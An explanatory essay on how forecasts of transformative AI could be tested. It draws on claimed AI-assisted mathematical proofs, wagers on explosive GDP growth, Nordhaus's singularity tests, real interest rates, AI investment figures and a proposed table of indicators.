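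The workshop failed because both sides expect AI to behave like an ordinary technology until strong AGI arrives. In the joint essay, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it in the next decade, and they think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The two sides' forecasts therefore differ more for later dates. A test in 2027 would hardly separate them, but one in 2045 would come too late to guide most decisions.

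The joint essay ended with a promise to develop metrics that would show which future was approaching, but by late 2026 there was little sign of them. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main work, includes CRUX, a project they began with many co-authors in April 2026 to evaluate AI on long, messy tasks. They had also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system. Both projects concern what AI can do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call such abilities necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, so even a perfect measure of ability would not settle the main disagreement.

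### Has AI independently discovered new science?

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed rising to infinity in a finite time. OpenAI's proof showed that it can if an outside force acts on the fluid.

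About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that two mathematicians had solved a related problem, and that it first tried smaller groups of agents on easier questions. People therefore chose the problem and planned the work, but OpenAI credits the proof to the AI system.

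The mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct, although they had learned little from its 166 dense pages. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University later found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In October OpenAI also claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, on the mathematical basis of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so that claim cannot yet count as evidence.

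The most famous result is less clearly the work of AI alone. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, after which, he said, Claude "far outpaced me". On the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported later that month that they had not released a data file needed to check a key step.

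On an ordinary reading, the joint forecast has probably failed for mathematics, more than two years before its date. A student who proves a theorem assigned by a supervisor still gets credit for the discovery. Defenders could answer that mathematics is not an experimental science, or that an independent discoverer would choose its own questions. Both replies are reasonable, and the joint essay leaves room for them because it doesn't define "independently" or "new science".

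Both sides made this forecast, so how much its failure would favor one of them depends on how confident each was. Suppose AI had a 45% chance of discovering new science by early 2029 under the fast view and a 10% chance under the gradual view. Both sides would have called the discovery unlikely, yet it would raise someone's confidence in the fast view from 30% to 66%. If the chance under the gradual view had been 40%, that confidence would rise only to 33%. The joint essay gives no probabilities, so nobody can do the real calculation.

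### How mathematicians settled what counts as proved

The Riemann proof also shows how a good resolution criterion works. Its 17 million lines of code are far too long for anyone to have read in full by then. But a mathematics blog had set out four criteria for accepting such a proof on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge released his. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers applied them within a day:

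- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof-checking programs, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

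These checks established that the proof was valid but not how much of it came from Claude, so a forecast about independent discovery needs a separate rule. The rule could require an AI system to prove a theorem from a list fixed in advance, with no mathematical help from people after it starts, and with a published record of its work for outsiders to inspect.

Even a claim that a problem will be "solved" needs a rule for what counts as solved. Superforecasters questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. By the Lean community's criteria, somebody solved one on 20 November. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each problem, will not consider a solution until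 at least two years after it appears in a qualifying publication, and then only if mathematicians generally accept it. If the forecasting question followed Clay's rules, the same proof could not count before late 2028.

### The 2026 growth wager

Economic forecasts are easier to test because governments already publish the data. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet made in August 2026 between three people who think explosive growth is plausible and two who do not. William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Benjamin Moll, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year, measured from its previous peak, in any quarter up to the end of 2033.

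The peak clause, which Moll posted, requires output in the winning quarter to be 15% above the highest level reached at least a year before. This stops a recovery from a recession from counting as a boom. If output per person falls from 100 to 80 in a slump and returns to 95 a year later, it has grown by almost 19% in that year but is still below its old peak. Something similar happened in the second quarter of 2021, when American GDP was about 12% higher than a year earlier but only slightly above its pre-pandemic level.

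MacAskill posted the clause that counts only human beings in the population. Without it, output per "person" could fall sharply during a boom if AI systems gained some legal status and statisticians included them. If 340 million AI systems were counted alongside 340 million people, total output could double without changing the official average.

The bet uses a named series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. If an estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions will not reopen the bet. If the Bureau abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide the outcome, but the bettors have not yet chosen one. They have not set any money aside either, so the loser's reputation is the only guarantee of payment.

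### What the odds reveal

At 4 to 1, someone who stakes $1 on fast growth wins $4 if it happens. The bet breaks even if the chance of winning is 20%, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. But money may be worth less to the winner in a much richer world. If each dollar won is worth only a fraction *v* of a dollar lost, the break-even chance is

1 / (1 + 4*v*).

When winnings are worth half as much, the break-even chance rises to 33%. This is a large discount for a bet that someone can win as soon as output per person is 15% above its old peak. If a dollar's value falls in proportion to income, a 15% rise in income would raise the break-even chance only from 20% to 22%, and income would have to double for it to reach 33%.

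The discount could be larger for MacAskill. If he wins, Moll will pay the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. If such a donation did a tenth as much good after explosive growth began as before, his break-even chance would be 71%. He may also have accepted the bet to make his view public, so we can't infer an exact probability from it.

Conversely, if Moll cares less about losing money in a richer world, he could accept the bet even if he thought the chance of fast growth was somewhat above 20%. His published view with Imas is much stronger: growth above 10% is extremely unlikely for the next 10 to 15 years. The bet has a higher growth threshold and an earlier deadline than that forecast, so Moll could win the bet even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

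MacAskill's side could lose the bet even if AI had changed a lot. If output per person grew by 14% a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2033, it would multiply by 2.5, and Moll and Ho would still win. The bet is much more informative if the fast side wins. Suppose a fast-side win has a 40% chance if the fast view is right and a 2% chance if the gradual view is right. A win would then raise a 30% belief in the fast view to 90%, while a loss would lower it only to 21%.

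In *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), an economics blogger at Marginal Revolution who likes to call betting a tax on nonsense wrote that neither side of this bet was talking nonsense, and that he would side with Moll.

### Barnett's bets on world output

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made two similar bets, one with Ted Sanders and one with the economist Bryan Caplan. Barnett bet on faster change in both. Caplan describes the bets in *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on his blog Bet On It.

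| | 2026 wager | Barnett and Sanders | Barnett and Caplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | US real GDP per person | Real world output or world energy use | Real world output |
| Rise above previous peak | At least 15% | More than 30% | More than 30% |
| Deadline | End of 2033 | 1 January 2043 | 1 January 2043 |
| Stakes (fast side first) | $60,000 against $240,000 | $1,000 against $4,000 | $500 against $2,000 |
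| Stakes rise with | Consumer prices | American share prices | American share prices |

The 30% threshold is much harder to reach than the other bet's 15%, partly because it applies to world output rather than US output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it grew by 15% and the rest of the world did not grow, world output would rise by less than 4%. However, Barnett has nine more years, which helps him if robots and factories take longer to spread than software. He can also win his bet with Sanders through its energy condition, which does not depend on how statisticians adjust prices for better products.

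Barnett's stakes also account better for money mattering less in a richer world. Linking the 2026 wager to consumer prices protects the winner only from inflation. Barnett and his opponents will instead pay the later value of shares bought in July 2023, because Caplan expected $2,000 in cash to be trivial by 2043 if Barnett was right. If a dollar were worth half as much in the fast-growing world but the shares were worth twice as many dollars, the effects would cancel and the break-even chance would stay at 20%.

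The terms Caplan published for his own bet are weaker in other respects. They don't specify which source to use for world output or who would settle a dispute. Estimates of world growth depend on whether economists convert currencies at market rates or adjust for local prices, and the difference could decide a close result.

Caplan bet against Barnett because he expects hundreds of bottlenecks, especially political ones. He doubts that world output could more than double in a year when people wait a decade for building permits, but he would lose the bet if output rose by just over 30% in a year. Barnett expects much faster growth unless people coordinate to slow AI down, but his bets make no exception for that case. The bets are therefore better tests than his argument, because he would still lose if a government pause in 2030 held growth down.

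### Does "normal technology" fit any outcome?

A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology asked what evidence would refute its thesis if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, all count as normal. The objection is partly fair, since the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay counts even electricity and the internet as normal. The core of the thesis is that AI produces benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, which gives society many chances to shape the result. It is hard to imagine an observation that would contradict this, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their later guide that many readers will find it "almost tautological".

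But Narayanan and Kapoor have also made claims that could fail. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives and comes into use within a decade, which sets a deadline of 2035. The essay defines strong AGI partly by its abilities, including learning, adapting and working with others at least as well as top humans. The definition still needs a test and a judge, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would know whether AGI had been built, even afterwards.

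Some evidence already counts against their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In "AI systems out-persuade expert humans", Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity costs the donor money, but many donors would deny that it is against their interests, so the prediction as worded could still be correct.

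Their prediction about forecasting has a different weakness. They compare AI with trained teams that may use simple automated tools, and they expect advances in AI to improve human abilities too. This is a sensible way to think about people at work, but it means the human side of the comparison keeps getting stronger. A fair test would fix the questions, the team's size and the software it may use in advance.

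If only the latest date counts, a forecaster can also avoid ever being wrong by postponing it every year, so earlier dates need grading too. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. They were right to change their minds when the evidence changed, and they published both sets of dates.

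### Is the dispute philosophical?

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over transformative AI is mainly philosophical. In their view, people rely on answers to three disputed questions that science cannot settle. The first is whether a machine can be intelligent and whether we could recognise it if it were. The second is how far into the past and future it makes sense to follow a trend. The third is whether technology will keep accelerating, grow steadily or stagnate.

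A forecast about transformative AI can be well written without settling whether machines can be intelligent. MacAskill and Moll do not need to agree on whether an AI understands anything, because their bet depends on GDP. A philosopher who thinks only living things can be intelligent could still expect machines to do most jobs.

The question about growth can be tested once it has a date. Fisher and Severini give the example of Theodore Modis, a forecaster who in 2005 fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet and predicted that use would level off at about 72% of the population. American use has since passed 90%, which showed that the figure was wrong, even though Modis had offered it only as a rough illustration. But the claim that technology will *eventually* produce superintelligence can never fail, because it has no deadline. Fisher and Severini's criticism is strongest against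 people who call such an outcome inevitable.

Philosophical differences often affect how plausible a view seems before the evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule allows for that. Suppose one person initially gives the fast view a 5% probability and another gives it 60%. After a result 12 times as likely under the fast view as under the gradual view, they would be at 39% and 95%. A second, independent result of the same strength would bring them to 88% and more than 99%, so both would expect the fast view to be right.

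This works only if the two people agree on how likely each result is under each view, and write down those odds with the threshold and the date before they know the result. Otherwise, one of them can decide afterwards that the gradual view had predicted the boom, and no amount of data will make them agree.

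## Which economic measurements would show a transformation coming?

MacAskill can win his bet with Moll only after growth has taken off, which would be too late for anyone who wants to prepare. Some other measurements should change sooner. The economist William Nordhaus proposed the best-known set in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defined a singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year, and asked which statistics would change on the way there.

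Nordhaus first circulated the paper in 2015, and a journal published it in 2021. The tests below come from the January 2017 revision. The 2015 draft also tested whether capital goods were getting cheaper and wages were growing faster. In the revision, he dropped those two tests and added one on substitution and one on errors in the statistics.

### Why cheap computing need not cause fast growth

Nordhaus calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet economic growth did not accelerate sharply. He attributes this to the economy's need for labour, energy and materials as well as computing. Cheap computing greatly speeds up growth only if firms can easily substitute it for those other inputs, which means an elasticity of substitution above 1.

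In his model, output grows at the rate

*g* = *α*(*a* + *k*) + (1 − *α*)*n*,

where *k* is growth in the amount of information capital, *a* is growth in its productivity, *n* is growth in labour, and *α* is capital's share of income. Suppose information capital and its productivity together grow by 12% a year and the workforce stays the same size. Output grows by 3.6% a year if capital's share is 30%, and by 9.6% if it is 80%. So the question is whether capital's share rises as computing gets cheaper.

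The table shows how a capital share of 30% changes under the usual formula, in which the ratio of capital's share to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (*σ* − 1)/*σ*. Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, and effective capital is adjusted for productivity, so a machine that is twice as productive counts as two.

| Effective capital per worker | Capital's share if *σ* is 1.25 | If *σ* is 1 | If *σ* is 0.8 |
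|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 times as much | 40% | 30% | 19% |
| 1,000 times as much | 63% | 30% | 7% |

With an elasticity of 0.8, computers become almost free but contribute little to growth. With an elasticity of 1.25, the economy comes to depend mainly on machines, which it can use to build more machines. Each generation of machines is also more productive than the last, so growth keeps speeding up.

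Even then, growth took about 70 years to explode in Nordhaus's simulation, which assumed an elasticity of 1.25 and capital becoming 10% more productive each year. Wages exploded too, because total income grew faster than workers' share of it shrank. A surge in pay would therefore not be evidence against an approaching singularity.

He also checked whether consumers shift their spending towards whatever gets cheaper. In American data on 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012, those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share rose.

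### Six tests and their results

| Measure | Prediction | Nordhaus's finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, but too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s, and about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but a singularity is about a century away |
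| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising | Rose, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Rising | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative |

The last test is a response to the claim that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. If other industries were getting much better computers than the statistics recorded, their measured productivity would surge.

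More recent data change these results little. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey put recent growth in total factor productivity at 1.0% a year, the same as Nordhaus's figure for 2000–14. Economists still disagree about the elasticity. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's early findings on AI are too uncertain to change the result of the last test.

Capital's share has kept rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in American non-farm business at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Nordhaus counts the remainder, about 46%, as capital's share. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. If capital's share rose by the 0.47 percentage points a year he projected, it would reach 80% in about 2097. His original estimate was 2100, give or take 20 years.

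The investment data have changed most. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) found that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made up 3.3% of American private fixed investment in 2022 and should reach 13.7% in 2026. They estimate that the AI capital stock was worth $620 billion before the boom and that a quarter of it wears out each year. On those assumptions, it would grow from about 2.4% of GDP at the end of 2024 to 4.5% at the end of 2026. This is the accelerating rise that Nordhaus was looking for, but it is in a small part of the total capital stock, since all private capital is worth more than twice annual GDP.

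Robin Hanson, an economist who has written for decades about growth driven by machine intelligence, responded to Nordhaus's 2015 draft in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He noted that the data contradicted four of Nordhaus's six predictions. He said the model was far from the only possible one of a singularity but set a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model that fitted the data better. This is a fair challenge to proponents of the fast view, because a model that predicts explosive growth should also account for the years before it.

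### How much warning would the tests give?

Nordhaus wrote that a singularity was far off and "will flash warning signals". That is true in his model, where technology improves at a constant rate and capital's share takes decades to rise. But the model leaves out automated AI research, the main mechanism of the fast view. He also acknowledged that the elasticity of substitution need not stay constant. If AI learned to do many jobs that only people can do now, past estimates of the elasticity would be a poor guide.

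Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year and the effect doubles every year. In the fourth year it would add 0.8 points, which is less than the usual variation in American productivity growth. By the eighth year it would add 12.8 points. Statisticians take months to publish productivity data and then revise them, so governments might have two or three years of clear warning. The negative results are good evidence that no transformation of the whole economy has begun, but much weaker evidence about the early 2030s.

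### Interest rates

Financial markets could give an earlier signal, because prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed watching long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting expected inflation. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or expect to die before then. If everyone tries to save less and borrow more, interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend.

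The simplest version of the theory is the Ramsey rule,

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. *ρ* measures impatience plus any yearly chance of extinction, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, the real rate is 2% when consumption per person grows 1% a year and 31% when it grows 30% a year.

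That second figure applies only if investors are certain of the boom. Suppose the real rate would otherwise be 2% for 30 years, but there is a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% after the first ten. If the boom came, the owner of a 30-year bond would be hundreds of times richer when it paid out, and would hardly value the money. The chance of a boom therefore lowers the bond's price today by about 10%, which raises its yield by only 0.35 percentage points a year. Even a 50% chance would raise the yield by only 2.3 points. Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors do not consider a boom certain, but they are consistent with a less-than-even chance of one.

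Chow and colleagues tested the theory on several rich and middle-income countries that issue inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure real rates directly. When forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real rates were about 0.6 points higher. For a larger set of countries, Chow and colleagues had to estimate real rates from inflation forecasts, and the difference was only about 0.2 points. Expected growth explained about a quarter of the variation in real rates in the first group and 1% in the second, so other causes matter a lot.

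There is also some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

In May 2023 the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited it as evidence that markets did not expect AGI. The paper also cited a one-year rate of 1.2%, but a one-year rate has little to do with 2043. By May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds yielded 2.7%.

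If AI caused the whole 1.1-point rise, the same arithmetic would imply that the probability investors assign to a boom or a catastrophe within 30 years had risen from zero to 28%. But large government deficits could also explain the rise. And a rate of 2.7% is not unusual by past standards, since ten-year inflation-linked Treasuries yielded about 4% in 2000.

### Why rates might not rise

Investors may not be paying attention. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that low interest rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly underestimating it. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because someone who bets against 30-year bonds may lose money for years before other investors agree, and few professional investors could keep their clients through such long losses.

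The theory could also be wrong about how much people would save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If AI creates treatments or experiences that nobody can buy today, money could stay valuable to people who are already rich, giving them a reason to keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept this possibility, and also that greater uncertainty about the future could lower rates by leading people to save more as a precaution.

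Interest rates could even fall during a boom. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the return on safe assets falls to nearly zero. This can happen if most of the gains go to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to have less.

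Some evidence suggests that bond investors respond to AI, though not in the way the Ramsey rule predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) studies American bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. They still appeared when individual releases were dropped or other economic news was adjusted for, though not all of them remained statistically significant.

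On the simplest interpretation, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd effect of good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi also consider the explanation in Maresca's model, a rise in saving by the wealthy, and the possibility that AI makes the American government more likely to repay its debts. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Thirty falls in long-term real rates of 0.1 percentage points each would add up to three points if they lasted, yet these rates rose between 2023 and 2026. Either the falls were temporary or something else outweighed them.

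It is therefore uncertain whether expecting a transformation would raise or lower real interest rates, which greatly limits their usefulness as a test. A real rate of 10% would still be hard to explain without expectations of extraordinary growth or disaster, but a rate of 2% or 3% provides little evidence about whether either is coming.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth could raise future profits but also the interest rate used to discount them. Governments might seize the profits, and the company that builds transformative AI might not be listed on a stock market.

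### What AI investment implies

Companies also reveal what they expect by what they build. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, used this idea to estimate how large a productivity gain would justify current spending on AI.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the five companies | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
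| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The 2026 forecast may already be too low. It includes $200 billion for Amazon, but Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to "Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year" (Fortune, July 2026).

In the model, a company that expects its AI equipment to become twice as productive wants twice as much of it. The five companies' spending from 2024 to 2027 totals about $2.45 trillion, but part of this only replaces worn-out equipment. If the companies expanded all at once in 2024 and then replaced a quarter of their equipment each year, this spending would increase their stock from $620 billion to about $1.67 trillion, or 2.7 times as much. So the spending makes sense if the companies expect productivity in the AI sector to rise 2.7-fold.

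The AI sector is small, so one such boom would have a much smaller effect on the whole economy, raising GDP by about 5% in total by the early 2030s. Wachter and Wachter also describe scenarios with one or two further booms, which raise GDP by about 20% and 58% respectively. They assumed a 50% chance of an extra boom in each of 2028 and 2029 rather than estimating it from the investment data, so the two larger figures are weak evidence of what companies believe. Even the largest scenario raises the real interest rate by only about half a percentage point, which is another reason not to expect much from the interest-rate test.

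The 2.7-fold estimate depends on executives being right. Executives were wrong in the late 1990s, when telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers wanted. Each company may also be spending mainly because its rivals are, in which case all of them could lose money. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leave out xAI and the smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Wachter and Wachter conclude that either a productivity boom is coming or the spending is the largest misallocation of capital in history, but a smaller boom could justify part of the spending and leave investors with losses on the rest.

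### Wages, hospitals and research

AI Frontiers traces the huge range of growth forecasts to three disputes, and in May 2026 it suggested data that could test each one.

Changes in pay across occupations could help show which jobs AI can do. If Acemoglu is right that AI will handle only easy tasks, copywriters' pay should fall while nurses, teachers and electricians keep theirs. If AI keeps advancing into harder work, pay gaps should narrow across many occupations, faster than retraining could explain. They were not narrowing in May 2026. Even if they do narrow, AI may not be the cause. American pay gaps narrowed after the pandemic because employers were short of low-paid workers. Employers rarely cut pay, so a fall in hiring would probably come first, as it may have done for young programmers.

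The second dispute is about whether institutions will allow AI to be used. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether adoption speeds up in health care and other heavily regulated industries, or stalls there while technology and finance companies keep adopting AI. It reported that AI use was below 10% in most industries, though the Census Bureau's newer survey question already gave a much higher national figure. The trend in adoption matters more than the level. Hours of use, or the number of decisions AI makes without a doctor, would be better evidence than the number of hospitals that have adopted AI.

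The third dispute is about whether AI can automate discovery. AI Frontiers proposes tracking patents per researcher, the time from starting a project to filing its first patent, and the share of drugs that succeed in clinical trials. None had clearly improved by May. The strongest evidence of automation would be research output that grew with spending on computing and no longer depended on the number of scientists.

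Mathematics may already be heading that way, given the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. They also show that paper and patent counts are weak measures, because AI can produce huge numbers of both whether or not they are useful. Success in clinical trials is much harder to inflate but takes years to measure.

### A set of indicators

No single measurement is both early and reliable. Investment rises first, but it also rises in a bubble, while productivity is a more reliable sign that changes late. A rise in investment, followed by heavy use of AI in hospitals and then faster productivity growth, would be much stronger evidence of a transformation than any one of them alone.

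The table lists the indicators roughly in the order they would move. The thresholds are illustrative, and supporters of either view might choose different ones.

| Indicator | Fast view predicts | Gradual view predicts | Data source | How early it would move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year real interest rate | Above 5% by 2030, if the simple theory is right | Between 1% and 3% | US Treasury, daily | Possibly decades ahead, but it could move in either direction |
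| Capital spending by the five largest AI investors, as a share of US GDP | Above 5% in 2030 | Below 3% in 2030 | Company accounts, quarterly | Several years ahead, but also in a bubble |
| Share of health-care firms using AI | Close to the share in the information industry by 2029 | Less than half that share | Census Bureau, every two weeks | One to three years ahead of productivity |
| Pay gap between high-paid and low-paid occupations | At least 15% narrower by 2030 than in 2026 | Less than 5% narrower | Bureau of Labor Statistics, yearly | About when AI starts to replace workers widely |
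| Share of drugs entering human trials that win approval, about 8% in the 2010s | Above 20% for drugs that enter trials in 2028 | Below 12% | Industry studies and regulators' records | Late, because trials take years |
| Growth in total factor productivity | Above 3% a year for three years in a row by 2032 | Between 1% and 2% a year | Bureau of Labor Statistics, yearly | Late, with little warning if growth is accelerating |
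| Capital's share of non-farm business output, about 46% in 2025 | Above 55% by 2032 | About 50% or less | Bureau of Labor Statistics, quarterly | Late, and slow to rise unless AI replaces workers quickly |
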